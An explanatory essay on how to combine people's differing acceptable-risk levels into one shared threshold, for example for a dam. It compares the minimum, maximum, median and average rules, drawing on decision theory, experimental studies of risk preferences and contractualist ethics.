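# Choosing one acceptable-risk level for people who disagree: the minimum, the maximum and the weighted average

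## What does it mean to set one risk level for people who disagree?

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm that a rule permits, over a stated period or for each action. Engineers and regulators use such limits to decide whether a dam is strong enough or whether an aircraft may fly. Many of these limits apply to a whole group, whose members would often choose different limits individually. Somebody then has to turn several numbers into one. The minimum rule takes the lowest number, and the maximum rule takes the highest. The weighted average rule multiplies each person's number by a weight and sums the results, with the weights adding up to one. Choosing among these rules is a question about authority as well as safety, because it settles who decides for whom.

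Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collect thresholds from several industries and describe them as limits on the likelihood and severity of harm together. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have at most a 1 in a billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public counts as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most advanced AI systems mostly set capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds of this kind. Capability thresholds trigger safety measures once a system can do certain things, and treat capability as a stand-in for risk.

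The unit in which risk is measured matters as much as the figure. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online textbook, describes a car whose technical faults cause 0.01 deaths a year when 1,000 of the cars are on the road and 100 deaths a year when there are 10 million. The public may well find the second total intolerable, even though each driver's risk is no greater.

People can set some risks for themselves. A climber chooses her own route, and her cautious neighbour can stay at home. But a dam has one height and one strength, so everyone in the valley below lives with the same chance that it fails. People who live around a power station share a risk in the same way. The risk under a speed limit is only partly shared, because a careful driver can go slower than the law allows but cannot control the car coming towards her. The Dutch government's Delta Programme sets a shared level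 openly. By 2050 at the latest, nobody behind the dikes is to face a chance of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000 per year. A resident who would accept ten times that risk in return for lower taxes cannot choose a weaker dike, and one who wants a tenth of it has little choice except to move to higher ground.

### How one person arrives at a number

A person's risk tolerance is the threshold they would choose for a stated harm and a stated benefit. The definition includes the benefit because acceptability depends on the choice being made. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that people who judge a risk acceptable are choosing between alternatives, and that the answer shifts with the alternatives, values and beliefs they consider. No single number can therefore express a society's acceptable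 risk for all purposes. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, made the same argument against the idea that some risks are too small to need any justification.

A small model shows where the number comes from. Suppose that a project ends in a disaster D with probability p and otherwise brings a gain G, while without the project things stay at the status quo S. Write u(X) for the person's utility from outcome X, a number for how good that outcome is for him or her. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the person multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up, and accepts the project if the sum is at least as large as the utility of the status quo:

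(1 − p) · u(G) + p · u(D) ≥ u(S)

Solving for p gives the tolerance:

p ≤ (u(G) − u(S)) / (u(G) − u(D))

The numerator is what the project adds if it succeeds, and the denominator is the distance between the best outcome and the worst. If the disaster is worth 0 on some scale of income or years of life, the status quo 80 and the best outcome 100, a risk-neutral person, whose utility equals the amount, accepts a risk of up to 20/100, or 20%. For someone whose utility is the square root of the amount, each further unit adds less than the one before. The step from 80 to 100 then adds only about 1.06 units of utility, out of the 10 between the disaster and the best outcome, so this person accepts a risk of up to about 10.6%.

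Risk-weighted expected utility, the philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative to expected utility theory, accounts for caution in another way. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) summarizes the theory, which uses utilities, probabilities and a risk function r. The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which is the least the person can get, and then adds each possible improvement in turn. Expected utility theory weights an improvement by the probability q of getting it, but Buchak weights it by r(q), where r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1 and r never falls as q rises.

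Her own example is a choice between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up guarantees utility 1, with an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of a further 1. Its expected utility is 4.01, so it is slightly better than the job on the standard account. A person with r(p) = p² squares the chances, which gives the improvements weights of 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, and values the start-up at 3.10. If r is the square root of p, the value is 4.88. The utilities and probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the values differ only because of the person's risk attitude, meaning how much weight he or she gives to bad outcomes beyond their value and probability.

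If r(p) = p² in the first model and utility equals the amount, the project is worth 100(1 − p)², because the only improvement on the disaster is the step from 0 to 100, which has probability 1 − p. The person accepts the project if this value is at least 80, which again means a risk of up to 10.6%. So two people report the same tolerance for different reasons. One gets less and less out of additional gains, while the other values every unit equally but gives extra weight to the worst case. A third, risk-neutral person would also accept at most 10.6% if the project could raise his position only to 89.4 instead of 100.

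An official could tell them apart by asking more questions. If the disaster left 50 units instead of nothing, the person with square-root utility would accept a risk of 36%, and the person with the squared risk function would accept only 22.5%. But if the official has collected only one number from each member of a group, she can't tell which kind of person gave it.

### Beliefs, stakes and attitudes

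It would help her to know why people disagree about a risky project, because the reasons can differ. They may disagree about the probability of harm. Two residents who would both accept a yearly death risk of 10 per million can still disagree about a dam if one trusts an estimate of 5 per million and the other an estimate of 40. Better evidence may bring them together, but until it does, their different estimates create a separate problem for any group choice. People may also have different stakes in the project. A farmer whose fields the dam will irrigate has a larger G than a pensioner who gets nothing from it, and compensating the pensioner could narrow the gap.

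Differences in risk attitude remain even when people agree on every probability and value every outcome alike. In practice, the reasons for disagreement are hard to separate. Fischhoff and colleagues favoured keeping questions of fact apart from questions of value, but warned that a clean separation is often impossible, because people's beliefs about the facts shape their values, and their values influence which facts they look for. Finding out how far real people's tolerances differ, and for which of these reasons, requires measurement.

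Whether a group should respect its members' different attitudes to risk depends partly on whether more than one attitude can be rational. If only one were, the group could treat the others as mistakes and correct for them. A growing number of decision theorists think that more than one can be, and *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma 2022) supports this view with the case of a patient who has a life-threatening condition and two possible treatments. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. Neither affects quality of life, and the patient values each remaining year equally. The average loss under Treatment 2 is 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient would choose it. A more risk-averse patient might choose Treatment 1 to avoid the chance of losing eighteen years. To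 Thoma, both choices seem rationally permissible.

In the tolerance model, a risk-neutral patient would accept up to an 11.1% chance of losing eighteen years to avoid a certain loss of two. A patient with the risk function r(p) = p² would accept at most 5.7%. The actual risk is 10%, which only the risk-neutral patient would accept.

The view has opponents. Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, calls expected utility theory the "reigning orthodoxy" among decision theorists and describes the book as a challenge to the theory's commitment to risk neutrality. Much of the dispute is about what utility measures. If it measures how much a person values an outcome, and the years are equally valuable, the theory permits only Treatment 2. A defender of the theory can instead let the curve of the utility function also reflect the patient's caution. Both choices are then rational,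 but utility no longer measures value alone. Buchak keeps utility as a measure of value and represents the caution with r. On either of these last two accounts, the cautious patient has made no error that an expert could point out to her.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, distinguishes coherent attitudes to risk from those that are also reasonable. Someone who never drives because of the risk of an accident, and so misses many good things, may be consistent, but most people would say that she gives the worst case too much importance. Buchak admits that nobody may be able to draw the line precisely. A group that wants to disregard an extreme member will therefore have to decide where to draw it, and that member will presumably object.

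### Ceiling or ideal level

A stated tolerance can mean two things. In the formula above, it is a ceiling: with D, S and G fixed, a lower risk is always better, so a person who would accept 20% would prefer 5%. Such a person has no reason to object to a low threshold unless it denies her a benefit. Suppose that a project carries a 15% risk and nobody can make it safer. The project is worth 85 to the risk-neutral person, against 80 for the status quo. A group threshold of 10.6% blocks it and leaves her 5 units worse off than if it had gone ahead.

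On the other reading, the number is an ideal level, and people dislike departures from it in either direction. Schaefer (1978), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About "Risk"?*, describes a psychological theory of this kind by Clyde Coombs. Coombs supposed that, among gambles with the same average payoff, each person has a favourite amount of risk and likes a gamble less the further it is from that amount. Preferences of this shape are called single-peaked. Some preferences have a different shape. In Schaefer's example, most people like tea hot and many like it cold, but few like it lukewarm, so their preferences over temperature have two peaks. Coombs meant to describe behaviour rather than prescribe it, and he left "risk" undefined. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, made the stronger and contested claim that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only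 on its target level of risk.

A person who doesn't enjoy danger can still have an ideal risk level above zero if the benefit grows with the risk, as it does on a road where higher speeds save time. Suppose a driver's yearly risk of death is x per million, the time she saves is worth 40√x points to her, and the risk takes away 4x points. Her net benefit peaks at 100 points when x = 25 and falls back to zero when x = 100, so her ideal level is 25 and her ceiling is 100. A limit of 1 per million would leave her with 36 points, which is better than no road but far less than she could have had. If asked what risk she accepts, she might truthfully answer either 25 or 100 per million.

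Banks distinguish between a similar pair of figures. The Financial Stability Board (2013), an international body that monitors the financial system, uses "risk appetite" for the risk a firm is willing to take on to pursue its objectives, within its "risk capacity". IACPM (2017), an association of credit portfolio managers, reproduces a glossary that defines capacity as the most risk the firm can take on before it breaches its constraints. People answering a survey rarely have separate terms for the two figures.

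### Five people below one dam

Suppose five people live below a dam that gives them water and electricity. Each states the highest yearly risk of death from a dam failure that they would accept in return, and their answers are 1, 10, 20, 50 and 1,000 per million. The second answer equals the Dutch flood standard. TU Delft reports limits on individual risk from various fields that range from roughly 1 to 100 per million a year. The first four answers fall within that range, and the fifth is ten times the top of it.

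The dam can have only one safety level. The group could adopt the lowest answer, the highest, the median (the middle of the five when ranked) or an average. The arithmetic mean is a weighted average in which everyone has a weight of one fifth. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five answers, which in effect averages their orders of magnitude.

| Rule | Threshold (yearly death risk per million) | Members whose tolerance it exceeds | Members who would have accepted more |
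|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Median | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Arithmetic mean | 216 | 4 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1,000 | 4 | 0 |

The same five answers yield thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand, depending on the rule used to combine them. Even "the average" is ambiguous, since the arithmetic mean is more than eight times the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean also exceeds what four of the five people accept, because the most tolerant person contributes 200 of its 216 points.

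Under the minimum and maximum rules, one person's answer sets the level for all five. The maximum rule produces minority tyranny, in which a few members impose a level against the wishes of nearly everyone else, because four people have to live with a risk they reject. Whether the minimum rule does too depends on what the five numbers mean and on what safety costs. If each number is the highest risk that person will accept, and engineers can cheaply bring the risk down to 1 per million, the other four get their water and electricity from a safer dam and have no reason to complain. If no affordable dam is that safe, the most cautious member prevents the other four from having one.

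## How far do people's risk tolerances differ, and can they be measured?

Unlike the five people below the dam, most people don't have a number ready for the risk they would accept, so economists usually infer their feelings about risk from choices between gambles. *All over the map* (l'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) compared such choices among 2,939 students in 30 countries. Each student was given 28 lotteries on paper and, for nearly all of them, chose between the lottery and each of a list of sure amounts. The point at which the student switched gives the certainty equivalent, the sure amount the student values as much as the lottery. An even chance of €20 or nothing pays €10 on average, so somebody who values it at €8 would give up €2 of average winnings to avoid the risk. The experimenters paid out one randomly drawn choice, with prizes of up to €30 in local purchasing power.

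From these answers they estimated the weight w(p) that people give to a probability p:

w(p) = exp(−β · (−ln p)^α)

For gains, w plays the same role as Buchak's risk function r. If α and β are both 1, then w(p) = p and the person weights each outcome by its probability. A lower α makes the person less sensitive to probability, so small chances get more weight and differences between middling chances count for less. A higher β lowers the weight on the better prize, which l'Haridon and Vieider call pessimism. For losses, a higher β lowers the weight on the larger loss, which they call optimism.

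Worldwide, α was 0.60 and β was 0.91 for gains. A student with these values would pay about €4.90 for a one-in-eight chance of €20, which is worth €2.50 on average, but would sell a seven-in-eight chance of €20, worth €17.50 on average, for about €15.30. This student therefore takes risks on long shots and avoids them on near-certainties. The pattern reverses for losses, so a single label such as "cautious" does not fit well. For example, the average student would pay about €4.40 to escape a one-in-eight chance of losing €20.

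### Within and between countries

Country of residence explained 13.3% of the variance in pessimism about gains, 6.4% of the variance in optimism about losses, and over 30% of the variance in sensitivity to probability. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people in the same country, and people would disagree nearly as much over a national limit as over an international one. Sex, age, height, grades and field of study explained little of the remaining variance, so an official can't infer the risk tolerances of a valley's residents from census data.

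Students in poorer countries were on average more risk tolerant. L'Haridon and Vieider's regression predicts that a male student in the United States would value a one-in-eight chance of €20 at about €3.40, and one in a country with a tenth of the American income per head would value it at about €5.00. At even odds the predicted values are closer, at €9.40 and €10.10. A related experiment found similar attitudes among Ethiopian students and a representative sample of rural Ethiopians, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise simply because students in poor countries come from unusually rich families.

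Within countries, however, richer people usually tolerate more risk, so poverty does not simply make people bolder. L'Haridon and Vieider leave open why the pattern between countries is the opposite. If people in rich countries were also less tolerant of shared dangers, a worldwide minimum rule would tend to let them set the acceptable level.

Every student in the experiment had the probabilities and prizes in writing, so different beliefs about the facts can't explain why their choices differed.

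### Different questions, different people

A simpler way to learn about people's risk tolerance is to ask how willing they are to take risks in general. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, asked 658 German pupils this question, nearly all aged between 10 and 18, and also measured their risk attitudes with 18 choices between sure amounts and lotteries. The correlation between stated willingness and measured risk aversion was −0.27, which has the expected sign, but each measure accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other.

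Risk tolerance is hard to measure partly because risk aversion is only one way of disliking risk. Two lotteries can differ in other ways that matter to people. For example, one might have four equally likely payoffs of 30, 70, 100 and 100, and another 50, 50, 80 and 120. Both average 75 and have the same variance, but the first has the lower minimum payoff. Economists call a person who prefers the second prudent, meaning that they would rather bear an unavoidable risk when well off than when badly off. Prudence includes a dislike of small chances of large losses, the kind of risk a dam creates. Temperance, a related attitude, is a preference for spreading separate risks out rather than facing them together.

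Schneider and Sutter found that prudence predicted pupils' health-related behaviour but risk aversion did not. A pupil whose prudence was one standard deviation higher scored 0.146 standard deviations lower on an index of addictive behaviour, which combined smoking, drinking and heavy smartphone use. The figure for risk aversion was 0.007, which was not statistically different from zero. Risk aversion was, however, associated with long-term precautions and eco-friendly habits. The effects are modest and the pupils reported their own behaviour, but the results are a reason not to summarise a person's caution with a single gambling score.

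The choice of gambling task can change measured risk tolerance just as much. When 1,507 people each completed six tasks for real money, the share who came out as risk-seeking ranged from 0% in a game of pumping up a balloon that may burst to 79% in a card game. The tasks also ranked people differently. Correlations between tasks ran from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 would mean that two tasks put everyone in the same order. Allowing for measurement error and skill with numbers changed little.

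People may have settled attitudes to risk that the tasks measure badly, in which case better instruments would help. Or they may work out a preference only when someone asks, and the form of the question shapes the answer. In that case there is no existing number to measure, and whoever writes the questionnaire already holds some of the power that the minimum, maximum and average rules are supposed to distribute.

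### From twenty euros to a burst dam

None of these experiments measured how much public risk people would accept. A person's tolerance depends heavily on the utility of the disaster, and lotteries over small sums don't reveal how bad that person thinks dying would be. The students in the 30 countries couldn't lose their own money, because the experimenters gave them enough beforehand to cover the largest possible loss.

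The probabilities also differ greatly, since the smallest chance in the lotteries was 1 in 8 and the Dutch flood standard is 1 in 100,000 a year. The formula for w(p) gives a weight for the smaller figure, but that weight is very sensitive to α, which for losses lay between about 0.5 and 0.9 in most countries. With β at 0.94, its worldwide value for losses, the weights are as follows.

| Chance of the loss | Weight if α = 0.9 | Weight if α = 0.5 |
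|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 16% | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 4.1% |

A 1.6-fold difference in the laboratory becomes a difference of about 200-fold at the odds that matter for a dike, so two people who look similar when they gamble for €20 might disagree enormously about floods. The formula may also break down at such odds, and the lotteries can't show whether it does.

Health economists come closer to measuring risk tolerance with the standard gamble. They ask a person to imagine living with an illness and to choose between staying ill and a treatment that either cures or kills. The highest chance of death the person would accept is a risk tolerance in the full sense, with a stated harm and benefit. Researchers use it to value life with the illness. If the highest acceptable chance is 10%, they give that life a value of 0.9, where full health is 1. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* points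 out that this step assumes risk neutrality. For a person with the risk function r(p) = p², the same answer implies a value of 0.9², or 0.81.

The 10% can be used to set a threshold without that step. But it comes from a private choice about one's own illness, with a cure as the reward, so it gives little guide to what the same person would accept from a dam. Researchers asking about the dam would have to specify the harm, the period and the benefit, and whether they want people's ideal level of risk or the highest they would accept. Even then the answers would be hypothetical, because no researcher can put the respondents' choices into effect.

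### When groups choose together

The rules for combining tolerances treat each person's number as fixed, but in a meeting people talk first and may change their minds. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, tested how much difference this makes with 156 students in Rotterdam, in 52 groups of three. Everyone first chose alone between pairs of lotteries. In the second stage, 21 groups decided by majority and 18 by unanimity, after as much discussion as they liked, while students in the other 13 groups kept choosing alone. In the third stage, everyone chose alone again.

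Some of the choices came in linked pairs. A student might first choose between €8 for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of €25, a 60% chance of €8 and a 20% chance of nothing. The second choice removed a 60% chance of €8 from both options, which left a 40% chance of €8 against a 20% chance of €25. Under expected utility theory, a person should choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a student chose the riskier option both times.

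| Second-stage procedure | First stage, alone | Second stage | Third stage, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing alone | 34.2 | 41.9 | 33.3 |
| Majority | 30.7 | 41.3 | 29.3 |
| Unanimity | 31.5 | 63.0 | 30.2 |

The unanimous groups took far more risk than their members had taken alone, and the members returned to their old choices once they were alone again. The majority groups moved by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the students who kept choosing alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the share of cases in which the safer option was chosen both times fell from 18.3% to 11.1% in the majority groups, while it rose from 20.6% to 23.1% among the students choosing alone.

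Baillon and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to how votes are combined, because the group choices did not differ significantly from the majority votes they simulated from the members' earlier choices. That conclusion is weakly supported for the unanimous groups, because the simulated votes produced two risky choices in 32% of cases, compared with 63% in the real groups. A test with only 18 such groups could easily miss an effect of persuasion.

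Voting can give a group an attitude to risk that most of its members lack. In an example from Baillon and colleagues, 30% of people choose safe both times, 30% choose risky both times, and 40% choose safe first and then risky. The 60% who choose the same way both times are consistent with expected utility theory. Yet if random groups of three vote on each choice separately, 56.8% of the groups will choose safe first and then risky. Voting also leaves some people dissatisfied. In the experiment, 31% of the majority decisions had a dissenter.

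Discussion had a clearer effect when one option was demonstrably better. In another task, one lottery offered at least as good a chance as the other of reaching any given sum, but the layout hid this. Groups in which somebody explained why that lottery was better chose it much more often, and their members kept choosing it when they later decided alone. Without that explanation, groups did no better than people working alone. A group that talks before its members state their tolerances may therefore correct some mistakes, but it shouldn't expect the differences in attitude to disappear.

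*Are individuals more risk and ambiguity averse in a group environment* (Brunette, Cabantous and Couture, 2015) reports an experiment in which 60 students in Nancy made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, once alone and once in groups of three whose members could see one another's choices but could not talk. Groups that needed unanimity had up to five rounds to reach it. On the fifth choice, 80% of these groups disagreed in the first round and 20% still disagreed after the last.

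Students under the unanimity rule made an average of 5.40 safe choices alone and 4.97 in the group, a small but statistically significant drop. Under majority rule, the drop from 5.93 to 5.80 was not significant. The two sets of students already differed when they chose alone, so the decision rule explains only part of the difference between their group choices. Brunette and colleagues note that Masclet and colleagues found the opposite in 2009, that unanimity made people more cautious.

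Unanimity in these experiments differs from the minimum rule because a bold member could block the safe option, just as a cautious member could block the risky one. Both had a reason to give way, since a group earned nothing from a question on which it failed to agree. Under the minimum rule only the cautious member has a veto, so the group takes the safe option if nobody gives way.

A group might instead leave the choice to someone who tries to judge what its members would accept. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies of choices people make for others, Polman and Wu (2020) found that people's predictions of what others would choose were "relatively unrelated" to what they then chose for them. People who chose for others also did not lean consistently towards caution. An official who sets the level for a valley may therefore fail to follow the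 residents' wishes even when she has guessed them correctly.

### The lowest and the highest answer

Measurement error does the most damage to a rule that relies on a single extreme answer. Suppose a large group's answers about the dam centre on 20 per million and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Suppose also that a second method gives answers with the same centre and spread, and correlates with the first at 0.3, which is near the top of the range for the six money tasks. Someone whose first answer was 0.2 per million, two standard deviations below the centre, would then typically give about 5 on the second method. Someone who first said 2,000 would typically say about 80. People who first answered near 20 would, on average, give about the same answer again.

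So the person whose answer sets the level is probably less extreme than that answer suggests, which means less cautious under the minimum rule and less bold under the maximum rule. This happens even if nobody misstates a tolerance on purpose, and it gets worse as the group grows, since larger groups tend to have more extreme answers at both ends.

The rules differ in how much one missing or extra zero changes the result. If the most cautious of the five people below the dam meant 10 per million but wrote 1, the minimum rule makes the limit ten times too strict for everyone, while the median stays at 20. If the least cautious meant 100 but wrote 1,000, the maximum is ten times too high and the arithmetic mean rises from 36 to 216. The median still stays at 20, and the geometric mean rises only from 16 to 25.

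Discarding extreme answers would exclude people who gave them sincerely. An official could instead use another method to question the most cautious and most risk-tolerant members again before either of them sets the level for the group. If a member's second answer is less extreme, the official still has to decide whether it corrects the first or answers a different question.

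## Should the most cautious member decide?

The minimum rule guarantees that nobody has to live with more risk than they accept. If the five people below the dam adopt their lowest answer, 1 per million a year, none of them can complain of a danger they had refused, whereas two of them could under the median rule.

Patients have a similar protection in medicine. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if most people with the same illness would agree to the operation. A dam puts five people at risk at once, and a defender of the minimum rule can ask why any of them should lose the right to refuse because the others face the same risk. The stakes also differ, since four people may have to go without cheap water and electricity, while the fifth fears for her life.

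### What each person could reject

The minimum rule also seems to fit contractualism, the view that moral principles must be justifiable to each person. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists usually test a principle by comparing people's complaints one at a time, so a million people's small gains don't add up to a reason for imposing a large loss on one person.

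Risk makes this test harder to apply, because complaints look different before and after the outcome is known. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes this as a dilemma. If contractualists consider actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks of most public policies, since a large enough project will probably kill somebody. If they consider only people's prospects beforehand, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everybody's gains and losses.

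Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends the use of prospects with an example about a million children threatened by a deadly virus. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a permanent limp. A second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but it could still be the better gamble for every child, and Frick thinks this justifies it to each of them. A third vaccine would fully protect 999,000 children but do nothing for 1,000 whom doctors could already identify by their genes, so nobody could justify it to those 1,000 as a good gamble for them.

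The argument for the second vaccine assumes that everyone would take the same gamble. Suppose one child's parents would accept at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of death to avoid the limp, and all the children must get the same vaccine. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* points out that contractualists who judge a policy by each person's prospects must decide whether justifying a risk to each person means respecting that person's own attitude to risk. If it does, these parents can reject the second vaccine for all million children, and contractualism leads to the minimum rule. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (Scharding 2020) finds universal consent too demanding and would use the population's average attitude.

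But Scanlon's test is what people could *reasonably* reject, and a reasonable objector considers how her objection would burden others. If the people below the dam can cut the risk from 10 to 1 per million for a few euros each, the most cautious member has a strong case. If her limit would leave the valley without a water supply, each of the others may have a stronger complaint than she does, even when the complaints are compared one at a time. Contractualism therefore supports the minimum rule when the added safety burdens others only slightly, and supports it much less as that burden grows.

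### A veto for every member

Write t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the tolerances of the n members of a group. Under the minimum rule, a project with risk p may go ahead if

p ≤ min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Under the minimum rule, the group accepts a project exactly when its risk, p, is within every member's tolerance. Each member therefore has a veto, however many others accept the project.

A veto protects people only if they are safe without the project. Suppose floods in the valley carry a death risk of 100 per million a year. A new dam would end the floods but carry a risk of 5 per million. A limit of 1 per million on dam failures rules out the dam and leaves everyone, including the person who asked for the limit, with twenty times the risk they would face with the dam. If the group applies the limit to floods and dam failures alike, it rules out both building the dam and not building it. The group can't guarantee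 that nobody faces more risk than they accept when every available option is too dangerous for somebody.

### Caution on behalf of strangers

An official who hasn't asked the residents what they would accept may have a different reason to be cautious. In Buchak's example, someone with a painful shoulder is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would slightly relieve a pulled muscle but do nothing for a spasm. The patient could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks an acquaintance who doesn't know his attitude to risk should choose ice for him.

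She generalises this into what she calls the Risk Principle. Someone deciding for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if she knows it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

To see how cautious this is, suppose that intense pain is worth 0, moderate pain 4, mild pain 6 and relief 10. A risk-neutral helper would apply heat if the chance of a pulled muscle was at most 50%. With the risk function r(p) = p², the limit drops to about 35%. A helper who considered only the worst case would not use heat if there was any chance of a pulled muscle. If r(p) = p² is the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, the limit under Buchak's principle is about 35%.

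She defends the principle by starting from the explanation a helper owes the patient if another choice would have turned out better. A patient in intense pain won't be satisfied to hear that he might have had a spasm, and the worse his condition, the stronger the justification he needs. But the helper also owes an explanation to a patient whom the ice left in moderate pain, so the helper can't consider only the worst case. If the helper knew the patient was willing to take the risk, the helper can point to that.

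The Risk Principle applies when an official doesn't know people's attitudes, while the minimum rule requires everyone's answer. The cautious person it refers to is hypothetical, so its level doesn't fall when the valley's population grows or an unusually anxious family moves in. It can also be stricter than the minimum rule, because if all five residents are bold but nobody has asked them, the default may be below what any of them would accept. Once the official has asked, the principle requires her to use each person's own attitude, which she can't do when the five residents have different attitudes and share one dam.

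Buchak adds that if she knew a "sizeable minority" would refuse a risk, learning that most people would take it could not persuade her to take it for someone else. She is discussing a choice for one person, who might belong to that minority. The remark gives some support to a cautious level for groups, but a single objector in a large town is not a sizeable minority.

Buchak also uses the Risk Principle to argue for a theory of how society should distribute benefits. She imagines people choosing a policy from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be, and gives them all the cautious default attitude. They would give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, while still counting everyone else's. Suppose five people each have 80 units, and a policy would raise four of them to 100 and lower the fifth. If the weights follow r(p) = p², society may adopt the policy as long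 as the fifth person loses no more than about 36 units. Counting everyone equally would allow a loss of 80, and giving the fifth person a veto would allow none. The worst-off person also may not be the most cautious, since a rich person can be very anxious about dams.

*Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) criticises this second argument. Buchak assumes that people behind the veil treat themselves as equally likely to be anyone. Weithman argues that, to do the calculation, they would have to know how many people would end up in each social position under every principle they were considering. He doubts that anyone could know this, because it depends on wages, tastes, technology and much else. Even if they could, principles that rested on such facts would suit one particular society, whereas he thinks that fundamental principles of justice must hold for all people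 simply because they are moral persons.

Weithman deliberately leaves the Risk Principle aside, so his criticism doesn't show that an official should be less cautious on behalf of strangers. He also accepts that Buchak's approach may suit some narrower questions. A decision about one valley could be one of them, since an official can count the people who live in the path of a flood.

Thoma questions the default to caution. Buchak says no reasonable person could fault a decision-maker for being too cautious within the bounds of reason, but Thoma finds no explanation of why too much caution should be easier to excuse than too little. Buchak's point that worse outcomes need more justification is a partial answer, but it does little to justify caution to a patient who would gladly have risked the heat and instead spends a week in moderate pain.

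Thoma also reports a challenge from Hecht, who argues that a risky choice on someone's behalf can be permissible if it might lift that person to a minimally decent life. A dam that brings clean water to a very poor valley might meet this condition. Jonker concludes nearly the opposite, that people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution when their attitudes are unknown.

Luc Bovens would permit caution even when people's attitudes to risk are known. In a passage that Thoma quotes, he writes that a person may reasonably choose "more conservatively for other people than these people would choose for themselves", even if those people are rational and fully informed, because the decision-maker is responsible for the result and may be unwilling to have a disaster happen while she is in charge. Thoma replies that if the decision-maker may choose which attitude to apply, it's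 unclear why she may be more cautious than the people she decides for but not bolder.

Bovens's view, applied to a group, would let an official set a threshold lower than any of the residents wants. This would take the decision away from all five residents, including the most cautious.

### One objector among many

The main objection to the minimum rule is that it can produce minority tyranny, as when the most cautious of the five people keeps the other four from having a dam. In a group of five, the others might at least ask her what worries her. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody will refuse almost anything.

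Suppose that one person in 10,000 accepts no risk at all from a dam, whatever the benefit. If the members of a group are a random sample of the population, the probability that a group of n people contains at least one such person is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For a group of 10,000, this comes to 63%. The last column of the table covers the case where nobody insists on zero. It gives the median of the lowest answer in groups of each size, using the illustrative distribution centred on 20 per million from the discussion of measurement error.

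| Group size | Chance of at least one member who accepts no risk | Typical lowest tolerance if nobody insists on zero (yearly death risk per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.003 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.0009 |

In a town of 10,000, the typical minimum is more than 3,000 times stricter than the Dutch flood standard, although the townspeople are no more cautious on average than the residents of a hamlet. The exact figures depend on the shape of the distribution far from its centre, which nobody has measured for dams. Anxious people may also avoid living below a dam. But as long as a few people have very low tolerances, adding members can lower the minimum and cannot raise it.

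### Paralysis and the cost of agreement

Ordinary activities put other people at risk, as dams do. Someone who drives to work slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that the principles contractualists offer instead of adding up gains and losses would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

Sven Ove Hansson, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), sees the same problem with an unconditional right not to be exposed to risk. He proposes that people may expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian accepts some danger from other people's cars and may in turn endanger them by driving. Scanlon also thinks that avoiding all risky behaviour would be too great a burden, so people can reasonably reject a principle that demands it, although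 they can still insist on reasonable precautions.

Morgan-Knapp (2015) takes a more cautious position in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, arguing that regulators should permit a socially beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can be expected to be worse off because of it. Strict safety standards are one way to meet this condition.

Morgan-Knapp's test is also less strict than the minimum rule if "expected" means an average over the possible outcomes. The earlier project with a 15% risk of disaster has an average value of 85, compared with 80 for the status quo, so it passes for everyone. A person with the risk function r(p) = p² values it at only 72 and would refuse it. The test would avoid some of the paralysis because it doesn't defer to every attitude to risk.

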